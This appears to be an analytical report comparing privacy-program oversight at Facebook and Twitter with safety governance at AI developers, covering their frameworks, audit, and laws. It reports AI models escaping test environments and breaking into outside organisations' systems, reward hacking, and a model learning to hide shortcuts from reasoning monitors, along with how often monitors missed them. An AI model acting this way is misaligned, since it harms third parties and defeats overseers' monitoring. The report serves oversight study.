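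*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta is confident it will win on appeal and calls the lawsuit an attempt to tax speech. The verdict is also little evidence about the program Meta built after 2020, because it covers statements from as far back as 2010. But if the appeal courts uphold it, the verdict shows that eight years of assessed privacy controls under the 2012 order did not keep Facebook's public statements accurate.

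The other case, which nearly every state had joined, ended in August with a settlement over harm to young users, including claims about children's data. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) lists product changes that Meta accepted. It will limit users under 18 to two hours a day, block them from its apps between midnight and 6 a.m. and hide "likes" from them. Parents can check whether Instagram stops working at midnight, but they can't check whether Meta's 2020 privacy program is effective. Even the FTC needed a 230-page report to form an opinion on that. But rules like the midnight block cover only harms that somebody has already identified, so they can't replace a review that looks for new ones.

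### Twitter under a new owner

Twitter's first order became final in March 2011, after hackers had twice gained administrative control of the service. It required Twitter to run a security program and have it assessed every two years for ten years. From 2013 to 2019, while these assessments were going on, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, but also used them to target advertisements. More than 140 million users provided them. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in 2019, and in May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million and accepted a stricter order that also covered privacy.

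Three months later, a complaint by Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, became public. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and that about half of its employees had access to sensitive live systems. Twitter said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. Zatko had a grievance, but he had also held the job that should have let him bring security problems to the chief executive and the board. If his account is right, his seniority and direct access to them were not enough to get the problems fixed.

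Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and soon dismissed about half of its employees. Within two weeks, the chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer had all resigned. The 2022 order, less than six months old and still fully in force, required the company to have a privacy program but couldn't make experienced people stay to run it.

The Justice Department described the consequences in a September 2023 court filing, using testimony from former employees. Twitter had launched a new version of its paid subscription so quickly that staff did not follow the company's normal privacy and security review process. Musk had also wanted to give outside journalists broad access to internal systems for the articles known as the Twitter Files. Employees worried about users' private data arranged more limited access instead. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair,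 told Congress in 2024 that Musk's instructions would have violated the order if employees had carried them out.

The government was defending its own investigation in that filing, and Twitter, by then called X, disputed much of its case. X accused the FTC of pressing the outside assessor, Ernst & Young, to reach negative conclusions. The government denied this. X asked a court to end or change the order, and the court refused in November 2023. Whether or not the accusation was true, a regulator can also bias an assessor, especially one it has the power to reject.

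The episode with the journalists is the clearest success in either company's record. Employees noticed a specific danger and changed what the company did, even though Musk, its owner, had told them to proceed. The FTC's order gave them a legal reason to refuse that didn't depend on Musk's opinion of privacy. But the safeguard depended on a few people who had stayed after many of their colleagues left and who were willing to risk their jobs.

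### Two companies already in trouble

Facebook and Twitter came under FTC orders because the FTC believed they had already deceived their users, so their cases can't show how often privacy programs fail. Both companies were also unusually large and had founders or owners with exceptional control. They earned most of their money from advertising that uses personal data, so they had much more to gain from ignoring their privacy staff than a bank or a hospital does.

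We also can't know what these companies would have done without their orders. Facebook might have reviewed fewer products and left coding errors unfixed for longer. Swift reports that Facebook deleted its facial recognition templates, which went beyond the FTC's requirements, but a company under less scrutiny might not have done so. Failures are also more likely than successes to become public, and Facebook's redacted files may contain successes.

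Facebook's record shows that a clean assessment from a reputable firm doesn't prove that a privacy program works, and Twitter's shows that a legally required program can lose its leaders within weeks. Both companies met many of the conditions that should favour strong oversight, including an active regulator, public scandals and plenty of money, so their failures can't simply be put down to neglect by outsiders or a lack of resources.

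## What AI companies' safety frameworks and the law provide for

Facebook and Twitter ran their privacy programs under government orders, whereas AI developers have mostly written their own rules for safety oversight, which they publish in frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies had one by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. California and the EU now require such documents from the largest developers but largely let each company decide who can stop a model.

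### Who decides at each company

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead. The officer's duties include approving such decisions, so the officer can presumably block a release by refusing, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two. The chief executive announced Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), so the pause doesn't show whether the officer could have imposed one alone.

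Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism afterwards. They have to approve the decision only if a major role is played in it by the marginal risk argument, which is that a new model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Presumably the same two people will judge whether the argument plays a major role. Prior consultation under the GDPR has a similar weakness, because it also depends on the company's own judgement.

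OpenAI separates advice from decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group consists of safety leaders from across the company. The group can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening protections (OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject this advice, but a board committee oversees leadership's decisions and the board can reverse them. OpenAI adopted this version of the framework in April 2025 and was still using it in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)).

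Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that version 2.0 of the company's framework named three internal councils, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a governance section, but an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google (2026) does name the Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. How effective a check the forum is depends on whether its members include people who aren't responsible for launching the model.

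The best available account of Meta and Microsoft is Stelling and colleagues' reading of their 2025 frameworks. Meta's leaders make the decision and consult outside experts "where relevant". The framework contained almost nothing on board oversight, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had required Meta to have an independent board committee for privacy since 2020. Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over risk. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework did not clearly define the officer's duties.

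| | Who decides on a release | Who else can stop it | What staff can do if managers ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, with a promise of no retaliation |
| OpenAI | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Board, by reversing the decision | Use a whistleblower policy, though the framework does not promise protection from retaliation |
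| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Nobody named in the 2025 framework | Little or nothing in the 2025 framework |
| Meta (2025) | A leadership team | No clear role for the board | Little or nothing in the framework |
| Microsoft (2025) | Designated senior executives | No clear role for a board risk committee | Report concerns, anonymously if they wish, with protection from retaliation |
| Company with a data protection officer (DPO) | Management | Supervisory authority | The DPO can go to top management or the authority, and the law forbids retaliation |

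### More power than a DPO and less protection

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a power that no DPO has, but lacks a DPO's legal guarantees. Anthropic's policy doesn't protect the officer from instructions, penalties or dismissal, and it doesn't specify whom the officer reports to. Anthropic could therefore remove an officer who refused to approve an important model without breaking its own policy.

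The officer's duties also conflict. The same person approves releases, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Under the reasoning in the X-FAB Dresden case, a DPO with similar duties would almost certainly have a conflict of interest. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting staff send complaints to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

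OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a DPO, since managers can reject its advice. But its members are leaders of the company they advise, and Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's leadership can also make decisions without involving the group. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a company to involve its DPO in every issue concerning personal data, though many don't comply.

Other employees have fairly good protection at Anthropic, at least on paper. The company promises to investigate reports promptly and to update the board on them every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. At least 200 employees must receive the full risk report, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading. But the complaints process covers breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks Anthropic followed the policy and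 still took too great a risk can criticise the draft report, but the board and the trust will receive that criticism only after the decision.

Anthropic can also rewrite these promises if its board approves, after consulting the trust. A DPO, by contrast, can rely on a law that the employer can't amend. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Frequent revisions are understandable when the technology changes so fast, and some of them strengthened oversight.

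### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The scoring gives equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

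Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best available provision on every criterion would score 54%.

Governance had the largest gap between typical and best practice. The median score was 20%, while a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% on having a board risk committee, at 90% each. Only Anthropic scored above 25% on having an executive risk officer. But ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on their procedure for deciding whether a model goes ahead. Most had therefore described how they would make the decision, but not who could independently challenge it.

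Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have mostly failed to adopt governance practices that already exist. Banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced models, but the novelty of AI does not easily explain these gaps.

A zero means that the framework gave internal auditors no stated role in AI risk. The company may still have internal auditors. Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA are publicly listed, and listed companies normally have an internal audit department. A company might also manage risk well and publish little about it.

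The scores can also overstate a company's safety practices. A company could promise an outside audit, hire an incompetent auditor and still score well, because companies earn credit for the promise itself. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them.

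The choice of evidence also changes the ranking. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, which considers a broader range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance. A company advised by people who know the criteria will naturally produce a document that satisfies them, so this needn't mean that the scoring was biased. But it shows how a company could raise its score without changing how it builds or releases models.

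These scores are therefore most useful for finding promises a company hasn't made. They are a poor guide to whether it keeps the promises it has made, much as the US government's count of privacy impact assessments made the State Department look better than Homeland Security.

### What has changed since the scoring

The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the catastrophic risks of their models. In other cases, pausing is optional.

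Outside scrutiny has become stronger in the meantime. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. This is better than Facebook's arrangement, in which the company chose PwC and helped set the criteria. But unless the trust demands a review, one is required only when the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

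Anthropic also commissions a third-party review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which was also the main limitation of PwC's reports on Facebook. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews in the current policy, but the policy still doesn't provide for a board risk committee or an internal audit unit.

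The most ambitious addition is a plan to let outsiders work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. They could notice problems that an outside reviewer of a finished report would miss. Anthropic still controls the arrangement because no law requires it.

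### How an AI developer could set up internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report to the board instead of to the managers they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses four choices an AI developer would have to make.

The first is what to audit. Suppose a developer forbids its employees to use a new model until the safety committee has seen the test results. The auditors could examine this rule at three levels:

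- **Governance:** they compare the date of the committee's approval with the date when employees first used the model.
- **Systems:** they try to open the model from an account that shouldn't have access.
- **The model itself:** they check whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability.

Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce experts, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues argue that systems and governance deserve more attention as risks come to depend less on the model alone. Their argument is reasonable, but a company that wants to save money could audit only its governance, and that kind of audit is the most like PwC's work at Facebook. A governance audit would have missed the coding errors in Messenger Kids, for example.

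The second choice is whether employees or an outside firm should do the work. Using employees keeps sensitive information inside the company, but they depend on the company for their salaries. An outside firm is usually more independent but has to be given that information. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists. Liu's research on financial auditors suggests that having a public body inspect audit firms could be a further safeguard, since the firms' clients had somewhat fewer data breaches after such inspections.

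The third choice is how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so roughly three could appear between annual audits. Auditing everything every few weeks would take up much of the safety staff's time. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend different frequencies for different subjects. A committee's powers may need checking once a year, and each new model's safeguards may need a quick review before release.

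Finally, a company has to decide how much its auditors can see. Policies and organisation charts are easy to share but reveal little about practice. Interviews and incident records reveal more. The best evidence is in the code, the logs and the model's test results, but this is also the material that thieves and competitors would most want. A company can reduce the risk of theft or leaks by granting access in stages, setting time limits, or making auditors work in a secure environment. If it withholds all the technical material, its auditors will have to rely on what managers tell them.

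Reporting to the board gives auditors less independence when the chief executive dominates the board. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning that independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. An auditor at such a company may also need somewhere else to report findings, such as a regulator.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover models that the company uses only internally, and it must describe the governance practices for implementing its other provisions. The law doesn't require a safety officer, a board committee or an internal audit unit. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains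 unclear. Developers therefore have some reason to make few commitments and to word them vaguely.

Developers can also keep their legal commitments separate from their more ambitious ones. OpenAI did this in May 2026 by designating its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that California's law requires. OpenAI (2026) says the older *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents. This separation makes it easier for a company to experiment with its voluntary policy, but it probably means that the fines for breaking a framework apply only to the legal one. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce the promises that outsiders quote most often.

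SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a superior, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A safety officer in California would probably qualify, which makes this the closest American equivalent to the DPO's protection. It is narrower, though, because it protects certain disclosures and not the job as a whole. For example, an officer who wants another month of testing because the results are unclear may not have evidence of a specific danger to report.

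The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. Under the code's eighth commitment, a company must assign responsibility for managing large-scale risks and for checking whether its risk management is adequate, and must report the results of those checks to its board or an equivalent body. According to Gomez and colleagues, the company can choose how to organise the checks, so internal audit is optional.

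The code does more than SB 53 to prevent conflicts of interest. In the arrangement it presumes to be adequate, the executive who monitors these risks is not also in charge of research or product development. This resembles the separation that the X-FAB judgment requires of DPOs, but the code doesn't give the executive a DPO's protection against dismissal.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it will require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. They will also have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Both laws regulate what a company discloses more than who inside the company has power.

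Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

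Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators. A government evaluator would not depend on the company for a salary or promotion, which would remove a weakness of both DPOs and company safety officers. The evaluator would still need enough access to notice a problem. If the regulator could block the model, the warning would reach someone with power over the company and no stake in the launch.

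### Privacy staff take on AI governance

Most companies that use AI don't build advanced models and have no frontier safety framework. Many have their privacy staff handle AI governance, meaning the rules and checks by which an organisation controls its use of AI. Troester-Falk's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* cites the IAPP's 2025–26 salary and jobs report, which found that 68% of privacy professionals had taken on responsibilities for AI governance.

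Privacy professionals usually share responsibility for AI with others. In a spring 2024 IAPP survey, reported in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), privacy was the function with primary responsibility in 22% of cases. Legal and compliance also had 22%, and IT had 17%. The newer figure of 68% counts every privacy professional with some responsibility for AI, while the 22% counts only cases where privacy was in charge, so the two figures don't show a trend.

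Companies often reuse their privacy procedures as well. Sentinella and colleagues describe, for example, adding questions about AI to an existing impact assessment. This is quick, and some of the old questions are still useful, such as what data a system uses and whom it could harm. But the new assessment is likely to have the same faults as the old one. If product teams already treat the privacy form as a formality, they will probably treat the AI questions the same way.

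AI also makes some familiar questions much harder to answer, such as whether a company can delete a customer's personal data. The customer may have a clear right to deletion, and the privacy team can find the relevant database. But if a supplier has already used the data to train a model, Troester-Falk explains, removing the data's influence may require retraining the model or special techniques that many suppliers don't have. A contract that promises deletion doesn't guarantee that the supplier can do it, so someone has to ask the supplier what it can delete and how it can prove it.

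Troester-Falk argues that privacy staff should keep the work they know and pass the rest to the right department. They can require a test for bias, for example, but data scientists should design and run it. Security staff should test whether attackers can manipulate the system. In many companies these teams are overloaded or don't exist, so the privacy office does the work itself. A DPO who chooses the AI system's safeguards must then monitor their own choices, a conflict that many European DPOs already have with impact assessments.

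In the 2024 survey, 67% of respondents whose privacy function led AI governance were confident they could comply with the EU's AI Act, a significantly higher share than among other respondents. Their confidence may reflect useful experience with the GDPR, but it is weak evidence of competence, since few of the French DPOs surveyed in 2025 said they knew the act well. Staffing was a more widespread problem, as only 10 of 671 respondents said they would not need more AI governance staff in the next 12 months.

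## How internal oversight at AI companies has performed so far

Events in 2026 give a better idea than any written framework of whether people at AI companies notice dangerous problems and whether managers act on them. AI models broke into outside organisations' systems during safety tests, training errors weakened one of the main ways of monitoring models, and an outside evaluator spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic checking how fast its research was accelerating. Developers mostly responded quickly once they knew about a problem, but some serious problems went unnoticed for months.

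This record is biased. Most of it comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish. Anthropic appears in it more than any other developer partly because it has published so much about its mistakes, so counting failures would make the most open company look the worst. People who resign publicly aren't typical of those who stay. Quiet successes mostly go unseen, as they do in privacy programs.

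### Break-ins during safety tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The news prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in transcripts of its own past tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, after seeing signs that Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's real systems.

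In the tests, a model tries to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Neither company realised this until the review. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

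Anthropic did badly on the first of the three steps for catching a problem and well on the other two. Nobody noticed the incidents for months, but the people who found the first signs were able to get every cybersecurity test stopped within a day. In its account, Anthropic doesn't name the person or committee that gave the order, so the case doesn't show how much influence its Responsible Scaling Officer has.

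That spring, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But in this effort it overlooked tests, particularly those run in outside partners' environments. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but usually ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. PwC's assessments of Facebook similarly left out acquired companies that still operated independently.

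Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found it in August in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked, while they were gathering material for METR to review, so the outside review helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

A follow-up letter from US Representative Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that such an incident could happen. If an employee raised the danger in the spring and a manager ignored it, Anthropic's oversight failed at the second or third step, and better monitoring would only partly fix it.

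### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 9 September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and withdrew part of its first account.

| | Anthropic in July | Anthropic in September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four |
| Earliest incident | April | January |
| Explanation | Mainly an operational failure, because the models had arguably good reason to think that the systems were simulated | Also a failure of the models, which explained away evidence that the systems were real and acted recklessly |
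| One model's decision to stop when it realised its target was real | Consistent with newer models behaving better | Possibly luck, because the model usually continued when researchers reran it |

The July account relied heavily on the models' written reasoning during the tests, which repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. For the September assessment, researchers restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. The model that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on even with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

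Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote, and said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a fair excuse for an account written in a week. But the mistake also favoured the company, because an open connection is less alarming than a reckless model and much easier to fix.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its existing monitors, itself an AI system, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. An assessor who relies on managers' assertions has a similar weakness, since a plausible explanation can make bad conduct look acceptable.

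By the end of August, Anthropic had installed software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the test, and alerts a person. It had asked outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to tell the model what is off limits, and to monitor tests in real time. It had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some remained paused. These changes are substantive, and an evaluator with access could test most of them.

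How much the models have improved is less clear. When Anthropic simulated the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Even so, about a third is a high rate for behaviour that Anthropic is trying to eliminate.

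Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic now tests for this, but the next failure may well take another form. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, and Anthropic will let employees share confidential information with METR.

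### Errors that Anthropic caught during training

Anthropic caught some other problems much earlier. Developers train a model partly by rewarding good results on tasks. Sometimes the model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

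By April, faulty training tasks were arriving faster than staff could vet them. Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and returned those to use only after fixing them.

thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the risk report that Anthropic published in August, quotes another case. Anthropic had made a dataset to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour, but because of a bug, the dataset also taught the model to behave badly. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour. Anthropic nevertheless restarted training from a point before it had used the dataset, and the final run produced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

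These three cases are the best public evidence that internal oversight can change an AI model. Each time, staff found a specific problem and the company gave up training time to fix it before releasing the model. Anthropic's account is the only source for all three, and it can't show how many similar problems staff missed.

Anthropic's review process also failed in some cases after problems had been detected. Automated monitors correctly flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the models continued to train in those environments. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

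The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a longer failure. For eleven months, conversations with contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models bypassed the filters that block help with biological weapons, because the traffic was labeled as internal use. About 50,000 people were involved, according to Mowshowitz. Few of them are likely to have wanted a weapon, so the direct harm was probably small. Anthropic was more worried that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere. Facebook's coding errors in Messenger Kids were the same kind of mistake.

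### A penalty that made a model less open

Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes while it works on a problem. This method depends on the reasoning continuing to show what the model is doing. If training penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, Google accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A manager who saw only the first figure would have thought the penalty had worked. Counts of data breaches can mislead in the same way.

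To its credit, Google found and published this error itself. It used the case to show why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning, so the disclosure also supported its existing policy. A company would find it harder to publish an error that discredited its approach.

Anthropic made a similar mistake repeatedly. In its August risk report, it estimated that the process that calculates rewards had been exposed to a model's reasoning in 0.2% to 5.1% of training episodes, depending on the model. The highest figure was for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks the exposure made that model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost all the causes, but it then found more. Mowshowitz doubts that it has found them all.

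### METR checks Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has also let outsiders criticise its risk assessments in public. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from Anthropic's models, and the company published two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests of the model. According to METR's updated review, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. As in the Snap case, outside criticism was likely to improve the document, but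 nobody had asked for changes to the product.

METR found a subtler problem in the August report, where Anthropic expressed more certainty in the public version than in the private one. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's progress, which it treats as an early warning of much faster and more dangerous acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

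In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its private evidence but understated how close the company was to its own warning line. Employees who received the full report could have noticed this. Anthropic said in its report on Mythos Preview that it shows redacted text to an internal Stress-Testing Team. Some insiders may have objected privately, but the public learned of the discrepancy from METR.

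### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR could make this comparison because Anthropic gave it unusually good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

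METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work, so it had less financial reason to please the company than PwC had at Facebook. But it still depended on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

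Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check would have been a useful test of the company's priorities, because spending is harder to embellish than a policy.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

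These figures don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which counts only acceleration caused by AI. Suppose that progress is *r* times as fast as before and that AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase. The pace due to AI is then

1 + *s*(*r* − 1)

With METR's central figures, this is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8, slightly below the threshold of 2. If progress were three times as fast as before, the result would be 2.6. Splitting the increase this way is a simplification, but it shows that whether the result reaches the threshold depends on judgements METR itself was very uncertain about.

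Outsiders can't check those judgements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR was at least able to tell readers where the redactions affected its conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers of Protiviti's report on Facebook couldn't even see how many people Protiviti had interviewed.

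Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions. According to an Associated Press report cited by Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. McCandlish is also a co-founder, which presumably makes him harder for other managers to ignore than an ordinary employee, but probably also gives him more to lose if a competitor catches up.

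### Anthropic reaches its threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

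The timing suggests that METR's work contributed to Anthropic's statement, but the company may have been about to make it anyway. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors in its filings for such a sale can face lawsuits. That gave its managers a strong reason to be frank, unrelated to its safety policy.

The announcement will test whether the threshold affects what Anthropic does. The company had planned to complete several safety measures by the time its models reached the threshold. One was to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees or models. In August, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to finishing all the measures. If it still hadn't finished by November, its models reached the threshold before the planned measures were ready.

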